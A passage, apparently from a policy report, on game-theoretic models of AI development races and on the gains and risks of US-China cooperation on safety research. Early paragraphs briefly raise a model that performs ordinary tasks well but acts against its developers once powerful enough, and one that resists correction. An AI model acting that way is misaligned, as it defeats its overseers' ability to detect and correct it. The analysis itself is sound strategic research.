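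A higher *µ* has the same effect, because it makes skill more important than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues think that people can do little to change *µ*, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which a team gains little by being reckless.

Whether safety work pays for itself probably depends on what it prevents. Users soon notice if a model invents facts or ignores instructions, so a developer that neglects these faults will lose customers. They would not notice a model that does every ordinary task well and acts against its developers only when it is powerful enough to succeed. Checking for this danger takes time and may bring no advantage in the race. The need to keep customers is therefore a strong reason to work on everyday reliability, but a much weaker reason to work on preventing loss of control, where the harm would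 be greatest.

There is little good evidence on how large the trade-off is in practice. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) treats safety testing as an "alignment tax" on speed. He cites OpenAI's decision to disband its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders resigned, as a sign that developers are avoiding this tax. But this example is weak evidence, because a company can close one safety team and still spend more on safety overall.

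### Knowing where the rival stands

In the model from Armstrong and colleagues, teams usually take more risks when they know more about each other, though one might expect the opposite. The table shows how often two teams cause a disaster when each team knows neither team's capability, only its own, or both teams'.

| Importance of skill (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody's | Only their own | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
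| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take the most risk because they have little chance of winning otherwise. A weak team wins only if its rival is also weak, which becomes rare as *µ* grows.

When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level on the size of its lead. Suppose it leads by 0.3 and chooses a safety level of *s*. Its rival can catch up only by choosing *s* − 0.3. The rival's payoff would be *s* − 0.3 if it won that way and *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win, where *e* is the level of enmity. The rival stops trying to catch up when these payoffs are equal, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as 0.3/*e* without being overtaken. At full enmity (*e* = 1), that means a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.9, the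 chance would be 10%. Public information is therefore dangerous when the teams learn that they are close.

In the last row, public information is safer than private information, because teams that dislike each other less need a smaller lead before they can put more effort into safety. But teams that know nothing are never worse off than teams with either kind of information. The paper says that AI developers in 2013 were close to that position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is harder to believe now that companies release models their rivals can test.

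### When luck helps to decide the race

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They model two states developing a dangerous military technology, where the state that performs better is likely but not certain to win. How likely depends on what they call the race's *decisiveness*. A small lead nearly guarantees victory in a very decisive race, but the state that is behind may get lucky in an indecisive one.

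Luck makes states more careful. Take two states that do not know their capabilities, with *µ* = 1 and full enmity. If the better performer always wins, they cause a disaster half the time, as before. If a performance lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time, the figure is 31%. And if the same lead wins only 55% of the time, both states choose complete safety, because cutting corners hardly changes who wins. (Abraham and colleagues' model has a similar feature.)

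Luck also affects whether it is safer for rival states to know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart may compete less, while states that learn they are close may cut corners to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. In other races, it is safer for the states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

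A mistaken belief about a rival can drive a race, as it did with the atomic bomb. American scientists pressed on partly because they feared that Germany was ahead. Einstein had urged Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, but Newsweek quoted him in 1947 as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Better information would have removed his reason to race, because Germany was in fact far behind.

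It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. The paper predicts that a race will be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and indecisive when researchers must search a wide space of ideas. If developers can reach superintelligence by making current systems larger, a small lead might largely determine who wins, and the danger could be greatest when two states learn that they are level. If developers still need several new ideas, luck matters more and openness is safer.

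### Running ahead of safety knowledge

In both these models, each side chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can watch each other and adjust their speed at any time.

Each developer chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. The more capable of the two systems is the frontier. Safety knowledge, which neither developer controls, advances at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen at any moment while the frontier is above the level that safety knowledge can handle, but not otherwise. The *hazard*, or chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above that level. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

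Until then, a developer's profit rises by *α* for each unit of its own progress and falls by *β* for each unit of its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both earn more when they advance together.

The paper focuses on two ways the developers can behave. If they *race*, both go at full speed forever. If they *pace*, they advance to the limit of safety knowledge and then move at speed *g*, the same speed as that limit. A developer that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, and the leader chooses how long to keep racing before letting the other catch up.

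If both developers pace instead of racing, each one's profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If one paces while its rival races, its profit growth falls by a larger amount, (1 − *g*)*α*, because it gives up its own progress and its rival's progress still hurts it just as much. These two amounts divide the possible values of the *effective hazard* into three regions. The effective hazard is the constant level of danger that would make racing exactly as unattractive as it really is. The right-hand column uses *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½.

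| Effective hazard | What is an equilibrium | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two amounts | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Only pacing | Above 1.0 |

In the lowest region, both developers earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so the game between them is a deadlock. Other people who would suffer in a disaster might still want them to slow down.

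The middle region resembles a stag hunt. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, a developer that starts level with its rival gets 0.40 if both pace and about 0.34 if both race, per unit of its starting profit. Both would rather pace, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a developer with a small lead would get 0.3396 by slowing down until a rival that always races caught up, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing, so it races too.

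In the highest region, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Whether developers slow down also depends on how far the frontier is already ahead of safety knowledge. If the gap is large, they would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, losing growth and facing danger throughout. They then keep racing even in the equilibrium that would otherwise lead to pacing. Two rivals that put off an agreement may therefore find that pacing is no longer worth it.

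#### Faster safety research may not be enough

Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, but it need not end racing, even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI capabilities (*g* close to 1). A developer that races then pulls ahead of safety knowledge only slowly, so the danger builds up slowly. Its reward for racing instead of pacing is also small. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to how far the frontier is ahead of safety knowledge, the danger and the reward shrink together, and racing can continue.

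In the example, when *g* is one half, racing is an equilibrium as long as each unit of distance adds no more than about 7.5 to the hazard. As *g* approaches 1, this limit falls to about 4.

The result depends on the danger starting at zero and rising gradually as the frontier moves past the limit of safety knowledge. If the danger instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as the frontier passes that limit, fast enough safety research does eliminate racing. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for AI. A gradual rise seems plausible for misuse and accidents, whereas loss of control might involve a sudden jump when a system becomes able to resist correction.

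#### Hidden capabilities

The analysis so far assumes that each developer can see the other's exact progress. In practice, companies keep their newest models private for a time. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between when a developer builds a capability and when it deploys the system, which is when its rival can first see the capability. During the lag, a developer can race in secret. By the time its rival finds out and races in response, the first developer has a lead that it never loses.

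Pacing fails at any lag if the danger is low, and holds at any lag if the danger is high enough. In between, it holds only if the lag is short enough. Suppose the hazard is constant whenever the frontier is above the safe level, and the other numbers are as before. Developers can then keep pacing with a lag of up to 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, and up to 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. With a longer lag, they face something very like a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would prefer that they both pace, but each would secretly speed up.

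Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the lag. They give the example of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

This seems to contradict the finding that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but the two models differ. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so what they learn can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's developers can respond to what they see, so each knows that its rival would react if it sped up. Knowing how advanced a rival is may therefore be harmful in a race that nobody can stop, while knowing what the rival is currently doing makes restraint possible. Two governments that told each other how advanced their systems were, but agreed on nothing else, might encourage risk-taking without making restraint possible.

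#### From firms to states

The developers in this model are firms that maximise profit. Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they give no argument for this.

In some ways, pacing would be easier for states than for the firms, which lose only their profits in a disaster. A government might also care about its citizens' lives, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to support if the players take wider losses into account.

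Other differences point the opposite way. A government may want its rival to fall behind even when this brings no profit, and it can probably hide a programme for longer than a company can hide a product it wants to sell. In the model, both players also know exactly how much capability is safe. Two governments would first have to agree on that, and each would have an incentive to choose a definition that suited its own systems. The division into three regions probably applies to states too, but the model cannot show which region the United States and China are in.

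### A rival that will deploy anyway

Tan reaches a much darker conclusion. In his model, two states are close to having AGI, and each decides whether to deploy it first. The system is safe with probability *π*. If it is safe, the first state to deploy gets a prize worth *V* and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both suffer a ruin of size *D*. Deploying costs *I*. The two payoffs are therefore

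- *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* for the state that deploys, and
- −(1 − *π*)*D* for the state that comes second.

The loss from ruin appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state deploys whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large that loss would be.

For example, let *π* be one half, *V* 60, *D* 100 and *I* 10. A state that deploys expects to lose 30, and a state that comes second expects to lose 50. Each state would therefore rather deploy, although it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built the system. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 20 to 120. If the ruin were ten times as large, it would run from 20 to 1,020. A greater danger widens the region because it makes the expected outcome of deploying worse without giving either state a reason to hold back.

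The danger of AI can even speed up the race. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. If an unsafe system would do 100 units of harm, this difference adds 10 units to the value of deploying first. If it would do 1,000 units of harm, the difference adds 100. The leaders who fear AI most may therefore hurry the most, as long as they believe they are more careful than the other side.

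All of this follows from Tan's assumption that if a state waits, a rival will always deploy an equally dangerous system first, so waiting protects nobody. The simple model in the previous section gave the same result for a state whose rival is sure to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that slows down keeps the frontier within safe limits, and its rival may slow down too when it catches up. Because restraint can prevent a disaster in this model, the disaster's size matters a great deal.

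Tan defends the assumption by saying that his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default. That may fairly describe two states that are weeks from deployment and cannot check on each other. It is less convincing for two states that are years away and can still respond to each other. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both sides are far from the finish, but he thinks it could cause a sprint near the end, when the state that is behind sees that it is about to lose.

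He therefore recommends that states agree to share the prize. If the loser received half of it, neither state would gain by coming first. In the example, a 45% share for the loser would be enough to stop a state from deploying while the danger to both states still outweighed the benefits. But each state would need to trust that the winner would hand over that share despite having overwhelming power.

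### People in a pretend race

These models describe what perfectly rational players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had real people play a similar game online. Participants played in pairs, as rival companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

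A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
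| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

People took a lot of risks even in the 90% group. If both players in that group always chose Unsafe for the expected nine rounds, each would earn about 7 units on average, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. But by choosing Unsafe just once, a player could beat a rival that always chose Safe. That one move carried a risk of only 10% in a nine-round game and raised the player's expected earnings to about 99 units. Each player therefore had a strong incentive to take a small risk, which caused problems when both did.

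Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its higher figure is hard to interpret because 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The differences between the groups are no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics.

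The researchers found the result in the paper's title by looking through the data afterwards, and it is fragile. In one of the fullest analyses, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). It is no longer significant when the researchers leave out each player's first move (*p* = 0.113). In simpler analyses, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly *more* likely to choose Unsafe.

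The evidence that players copied each other is better, but still not certain. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The link is less than half as strong, and just misses statistical significance, when the analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these associations do not show that one player's move caused the other's.

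The participants are poor stand-ins for governments. They played for about twenty minutes, for a bonus of at most £5, against a stranger they could not talk to. A government has advisers and has to keep dealing with its rival afterwards. The largest difference is that only the winner could suffer a setback in the experiment, whereas everyone suffers in the case that most worries AI researchers. The experiment is therefore a better test of how companies might gamble with their own money than of how states would treat a shared danger. It gives some support to the idea that people respond to reckless rivals by being reckless themselves, which is also what makes racing an equilibrium in the models.

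Whether falling behind makes a state take more risks probably depends on how much it fears the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a leading state and a laggard that can each use a technology before learning to make it safe. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same line of work shows that a larger gap between the states lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A wide American lead could therefore make the race safer if China thought it could accept coming second, and more dangerous if it did not.

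## What could rivals gain from joint safety work?

Rivals could gain from joint safety work by no longer paying twice for the same results, and by doing research that would help both of them but that neither would fund alone. Nobody appears to have estimated how much these gains would be worth to the United States and China. A simple model suggests that the additional research could easily be worth more than the savings. Another model shows how safety research could leave both sides worse off.

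In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety knowledge grows at a rate developers cannot change, and even fast growth does not necessarily end a race. In reality, someone has to pay for that knowledge, and it also protects many people who do not help fund it.

### Why each state buys too little safety

A *public good* benefits everyone, whoever paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. Ocean fish are not a public good, because one country's catch leaves fewer for the others. Neither is a satellite network, because its owner can lock others out.

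A method for controlling an AI system is more like the satellite network. Any number of developers can use it at once, but whoever discovers it can keep it secret. The lower risk of disaster from using it is a true public good. If a Chinese company prevents an accident that would have spread around the world, Americans are safer too, and nobody can exclude them from that benefit. Blomquist and colleagues make a similar distinction between safety itself and the tools that provide it. They add that the staff, money and computing power for safety research are private goods, which only one project can use at a time.

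Each state benefits from the other's safety work for free, so each has a reason to let the other pay for it. The same thing happens inside a country, where a company pays the full cost of its precautions while most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. A government can correct this with rules or subsidies, but no higher authority can do the same for two governments.

A large state may still fund a good deal of safety research by itself. The economist Mancur Olson called actors a "privileged group" when they have so much at stake that they will provide a public good whatever others do, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the great powers might be such a group on AI safety. But a state acting alone will fund only as much safety research as serves its own interests, which is less than would be best for both rivals.

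### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that *E* is the amount of useful safety research in the world. Each of two states gains 12√*E* from it, minus 1 for every unit of effort the state makes itself. The square root means that each extra unit of research helps less than the one before. The states work separately, and a quarter of their combined effort repeats work the other has already done, so *E* is three-quarters of their combined effort. These numbers are made up to illustrate the pattern.

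A state keeps spending until one more unit brings it a benefit of 1. One more unit adds 0.75 to *E*, which is worth 0.75 × 6/√*E* to the state. That equals 1 when √*E* is 4.5, so *E* is 20.25 and the two states spend 27 in all. If they split the spending equally, each spends 13.5 and gains 54, for a net gain of 40.5.

If the two rivals pool the same 27 and duplicate no work, each nets 12√27 − 13.5, or 48.9. If they also choose the budget that maximizes their combined net gain, they spend 144 in total, and each gains 144, pays 72 and nets 72.

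| Arrangement | Total spending | Each state nets |
|---|---|---|
| Working apart | 27 | 40.5 |
| Same budget, no duplication | 27 | 48.9 |
| No duplication, but each sets its own budget | 36 | 54 |
| Joint budget, but a quarter still duplicated | 108 | 54 |
| Joint budget, no duplication | 144 | 72 |

Each state misses out on 31.5 by working apart, 8.4 from duplication and 23.1 from underspending. The split would be different if the states corrected the underspending before the duplication, but in either order they need to correct both to reach 72.

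The two states underspend on safety research because neither counts what its research is worth to the other. At the point where a state stops spending, one more unit of research would bring it a benefit of 1, just enough to cover the cost, and would give its rival the same benefit for free.

Duplication and underspending also need different remedies. In this example, neither state gains by hiding its results, because its rival would then waste effort on repeating them and both would be less safe. Once they have agreed to share, they have no reason to stop. The budget is another matter. Suppose they share everything and each can spend either 18 or 72. If both spend 72, each nets 72. A state that spends 18 while its rival spends 72 nets 95.8, and the rival nets 41.8. If both spend 18, each nets 54. That is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to spend more would need some means of enforcement.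 (The example assumes that states care only about their own safety. A state that also worried about helping its rival to get ahead might well hide its results.)

The size of the gain depends on how much work the two states duplicate. If they repeat a share *d* of their work, each nets 54 × (1 − *d*) by working apart, which is 48.6 if they repeat a tenth and 27 if they repeat half. Even with no duplication, they fall 18 short of what they could have.

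A race probably makes this worse. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would divert time and money from safety research and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. In the example, suppose the race doubles the cost of safety effort because the best engineers are busy making systems more powerful. Working apart, the two states then buy 6.75 units of effort instead of 27, and the most that each could gain by cooperating falls from 31.5 to 15.75.

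### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

The example adds together the two states' contributions. Economists traditionally treated all public goods this way, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some depend on the largest single contribution and others on the smallest. His example of a good that depends on the smallest is the sea wall of a low-lying island, where each citizen builds a section and the lowest section determines whether everyone gets flooded. Asteroid deflection depends on the largest contribution, since one working system is enough for the whole planet.

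Barrett's *Why cooperate?* divides global public goods along the same lines. One state, or a few, can supply a best-effort good. A weakest-effort good depends on the states that contribute least, and a total-effort good depends on the combined effort of all states. Barrett treats mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do, as a separate problem. A pause in AI development would be an example of mutual restraint.

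The kind of good changes what the states need from each other. Here is the same invented example with no duplication, under each of the three rules:

| What counts | Working apart | Best joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | They spend 36 between them, and each nets 54 if they split it evenly | They spend 144, and each nets 72 |
| Best effort | One spends 36 and nets 36; the other spends nothing and nets 72 | They share the cost of one project of 144, and each nets 72 |
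| Weakest effort | They match each other at any level from 0 to 36, and each nets between 0 and 36 | Each spends 36 and nets 36 |

When only the best single effort counts, each state would like the other to pay for it. Both may wait, so that nobody does the work, or both may pay, so that one of them wastes its money. They need a way to share the cost.

When protection depends on the weaker effort, neither state can free-ride, because its own neglect would expose it to the danger. But neither wants to do more than the other. A state that spends 36 while its rival spends nothing gets no protection and loses 36. This is a stag hunt with many possible levels of effort instead of two, and the states need confidence in each other more than they need money. Even with that confidence, the outcome may be inefficient, since Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private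 Information* that even the best equilibrium is inefficient when each side alone knows how much its contribution costs.

Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride least when the weakest effort determines the result and most when the best effort does. Their experiments strongly confirmed this when players moved one after the other. The result may not apply to states working in secret, because governments have much more trouble seeing what others have contributed than laboratory players do.

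#### Which kind is AI safety?

AI safety involves all three kinds of effort. Blomquist and colleagues put common standards for assessing AI systems under total effort, since developers could move to countries that stayed out. They put breakthroughs in making systems robust, or in proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended, under best effort. They put basic precautions and monitoring under weakest effort, because an unsafe system built anywhere could endanger everyone.

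Shared data on accidents also seems to be a total-effort good, since every report adds a little to what people know. Alignment research is harder to classify. Finding a method that works depends on the best effort, because other developers can copy it. But the method protects people only from the systems whose developers use it, so its adoption depends on the weakest effort. If an American laboratory solved alignment and kept the solution secret, a Chinese system could still get out of control.

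A state that finds such a method therefore has a selfish reason to share it with a rival, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union how to lock nuclear weapons. Self-interest is a better argument for sharing than generosity, and it applies even if the rival has nothing to offer in return. The argument is weaker for a method that also makes systems more powerful.

It is less clear how many developers have to take part. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes probably could not cause a global disaster, because building the most advanced systems takes enormous amounts of computing power. If they all could, cooperation between two states would achieve little. As long as advanced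 systems need that much computing power, the weakest link is the least careful of the leading developers, and most leading developers are American or Chinese.

### Where the gains would come from

Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas in which rivals might do technical work together: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluation. They focus mainly on the risks of cooperating, but they also mention many of the benefits. Other benefits follow from how research works.

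**Accidents and failed experiments.** Public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep private. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that governments start by agreeing on what counts as an incident, so that each can understand the other's records. The governments would also have to agree on which incidents to report, in how much detail and to whom.

Pooling incident reports is most useful for rare faults. Suppose a dangerous fault appears on average once a year in American systems and once a year in Chinese ones. A country that watches only its own systems has a 37% chance of seeing no case in a given year. If the two countries pool their reports, the chance that neither sees one is 14%. Pooling helps only if the systems are similar enough to share the fault, which is plausible because developers in both countries train similar kinds of neural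 networks.

Rivals could also gain from sharing failed experiments. Researchers seldom publish safety techniques that did not work, so another laboratory may spend months trying the same ones. A short list of what each side has tried and abandoned would take very little work to produce.

Joint safety work could also help prevent a crisis. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Xiao proposes that the United States and China hold joint or parallel exercises on such failures and explore ways to communicate when nobody is sure who caused an incident. If this prevented even one serious crisis, it could be worth more than all the savings from avoiding duplicate research.

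A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in another language. Bucknall and colleagues think global cooperation would be especially useful here, because testers need to know the language and culture well. American and Chinese teams could each use their own language to test the other's public models, without revealing anything secret.

The same goes for findings about how models work internally. A technique for detecting deception in one company's models may depend on a quirk of how that company trains them. If it also works on models from another country, built by different people and trained on different data, researchers have more reason to trust it.

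**Replication and common tests.** Some test results are wrong. For example, a model's score will be too high if its training data included the test questions. Another team can catch such errors, but only if it knows exactly how the first team ran the test. Common methods would make errors easier to catch and let one country build on another's results. Xiao also suggests talks on terminology, which would matter if two governments tried to agree on how much capability is safe.

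**Verification tools** are ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Joint work can make these tools more acceptable to both sides. If American engineers alone design a device for monitoring data centres, Chinese officials may suspect that it does more than monitor and refuse to install it, which would make it worthless to both sides. Bucknall and colleagues argue that joint development would help both sides trust the result and fit it to their existing equipment.

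By the logic of the invented example, two states that work separately on verification may get almost nothing for their money, because they need the same tool and both have to trust it. The technology is still at an early stage, though. Methods for verifying the use of computing power would probably have to withstand physical tampering, and methods for proving that software behaves correctly do not yet work on large language models.

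**Shared computers.** Some safety experiments need very large models, which few universities can afford to run. Bucknall and colleagues raise the possibility of an international computing cluster for safety research. CERN, the European physics laboratory, is one precedent for sharing such costs. Researchers could also use the cluster to test verification tools before anyone relies on them. A cluster would be the easiest item on this list to misuse, because the same machines can train dangerous systems.

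### What anyone has measured

None of this provides an estimate of the total gain. Bucknall and colleagues say they did not investigate the specific benefits of each area and leave that to later research. Xiao plausibly claims that talk of a race leads to duplicated effort and blind spots, but gives no figures for either.

The amount of safety research is hard to measure. People define AI safety in different ways, and developers have an incentive to describe ordinary improvements as safety work, which Blomquist and colleagues call "safety-washing". Safety's share of AI research and spending is much larger if it includes techniques that also make models more useful, such as training on human feedback. A figure for either country would mean little without a list of what it includes, and comparing the two would require the same list for both.

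Joint papers are easy to count and show that American and Chinese safety researchers work together, but they do not show what either country learned that it would otherwise have missed.

Governments have also tested models together. The American and British AI Safety Institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot exercise using software from two members, Inspect from Britain and Moonshot from Singapore. These exercises show that governments can share test software and work on the same model. China took part in neither, so the exercises are weak evidence about cooperation between rivals. Measuring the gain from joint testing would require comparing what the institutes found together with what each would have found alone.

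The United States and China were among the 30 countries involved in the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, whose interim version appeared in May 2024. The report reviews existing research and contains no new experiments. It still has some value, because two governments that read the same review may come closer to agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

### Is most of it public already?

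Rivals already get part of the gain from joint safety work through published research. Blomquist and colleagues note that open publication has been normal in AI safety, and that even results companies protect for a time tend to influence the rest of the field eventually. A Chinese researcher can read an American paper the day it comes out, without any treaty.

However, publishing research mostly helps by reducing duplication, and it can't provide research that nobody has paid for. In the invented example, if both states published everything and read everything, each would net 54 instead of 40.5. Each could still gain another 18 if they agreed to spend more.

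AI laboratories often withhold information about accidents, failed experiments and tests of unreleased models, which are among the things a rival would learn most from. They may withhold more as AI becomes more important to national security.

Blomquist and colleagues point out that a company may spend less on safety research if it has to pay for the work and then give the results away. A government that wants its companies to share their findings with foreign rivals may therefore need to fund some of the research itself.

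### When duplication is useful

Some repeated work is useful, though the example treats all of it as waste. Suppose a laboratory wrongly approves a dangerous system 10% of the time. If two laboratories test the system independently, both will approve it only 1% of the time. If they use the same flawed test, that figure could be close to 10%, because they will make the same mistake.

Separate attempts are also useful when nobody knows which approach will work. If two teams each have an independent 30% chance of finding a way to control advanced AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. A merged team that backed a single approach would need a 51% chance of success to do as well.

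Large joint projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues mention ITER, a project to develop fusion power that is funded jointly by rival states. It is nine years behind schedule, and private companies are on course to overtake it. In the invented example, a joint programme that spent the same 27 as two separate ones, but lost a quarter of it to committees and delays, would leave each state with 40.5, the same as if they worked apart. The joint programme would do better only if the states also agreed to spend more.

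This is a good argument against putting all safety research into one international laboratory, but a much weaker one against sharing results. Two teams that know what the other is doing can deliberately choose different approaches, or repeat an experiment because they doubt the answer, whereas two teams that work in secret may pick the same approach without ever knowing it. Alignment research is therefore probably best done by separate teams that tell each other a great deal about their work. Verification tools are the main exception, since both sides have to trust the same device.

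### Safer technology may tempt both sides to hurry

The most troubling objection is that safety research can make a race more dangerous. A driver with better brakes may drive faster, and a state with a safer version of a risky technology may use it sooner. Economists call this *risk compensation*. It is a central finding of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race between a leader and a laggard.

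In their model, two states compete to use a technology that would give the winner a lasting advantage. Each state's knowledge can rise through three levels, and a state at the third level can use the technology without danger. Until then, a state can wait or use the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also use a weaker version that it understands better. Using a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, the level of enmity.

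In one of the paper's examples, *e* is 0.3, the leader is at the second level and the laggard is at the first. Each time a state tries the weaker version, the risk of disaster is fixed at 5%. The table shows what happens if researchers make the most powerful version safer. Its last column gives the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the paper's settings.

| Risk each time a state tries its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
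|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both use the most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both use the most powerful version at once | 17% |
| 10% | Both use the most powerful version at once | 11% |
| 5% | Both use the most powerful version at once | 5% |

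When the technology's risk is 22%, both states hold back because it is so dangerous. Safety research that lowers the risk to 16% makes the technology just safe enough to tempt them, and the overall risk of disaster rises from 4% to 17%. Both states' average payoffs fall, the leader's from −0.10 to −0.18 and the laggard's from −0.27 to −0.41. Once both are using the most powerful version, further safety progress helps, but even at 5% the race is slightly more dangerous than it was at 22%.

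The states change their behaviour at about 17% and 20% in this example. The exact figures depend on the settings, but the pattern holds under several changes to the model, including adding a third competitor and a technology that never becomes completely safe. The table assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, so a real race could turn out worse.

Fully autonomous weapons might be a real case. According to the paper, the major powers have held back from using them for fear of horrific mistakes. If the weapons become somewhat more reliable, governments may judge them safe enough while the risk is still substantial.

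More enmity between rivals never makes a race safer, but it does make safety research less likely to backfire. States that badly want to win will use their most powerful technology anyway, so making it safer lowers the risk without much effect on their choices. Less hostile states are more likely to be holding back, and partial progress on safety could persuade them to use that technology. The possibility of backfiring is therefore a serious objection to joint safety work if the United States and China are showing some restraint because AI frightens them, but a much weaker one if they are already racing as hard as they can.

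Some safety research does not make a technology more tempting to use. The model covers research that lowers the danger, but tests and incident reports often reveal danger that nobody knew about. A government that thinks a system has a 5% risk of disaster may slow down when it learns that the true figure is 20%. Verification tools let a state check that its rival is holding back, without making the system itself safer to use. Joint work on tests, incidents and verification is therefore less exposed to this objection than joint work on techniques that make powerful systems safe enough to deploy.

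Stafford, Trager and Dafoe suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety result until it lowers the risk substantially. They also suggest making a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states choose it over the more dangerous one. Both ideas make sense in the model, but the first is hard to follow in practice. A researcher who has cut a risk by a third cannot tell whether governments are at a point where this helps or backfires, and holding back the result also does harm if they are already racing.

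States could instead make sharing part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement because each side does better by keeping to it. When the reward for leading is high, the pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two states. Under such a deal, the laggard would risk losing access to shared knowledge if it sped up.

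## Are the United States and China in such an equilibrium now?

The United States and China are probably in an equilibrium in which both race, because neither would want to stop for long on its own. It is much less certain that both would prefer to slow down together. If either would rather keep racing than slow down together, an agreed pause would not benefit both.

The United States and China both seem to want some cooperation on safety. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The channel was still not working in mid-November, and neither government seems to have announced any joint research.

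The claim that two states are stuck in a bad equilibrium has three parts:

- Each state is racing.
- Each would lose, by its own lights, if it alone stopped.
- Both would prefer a cooperative outcome.

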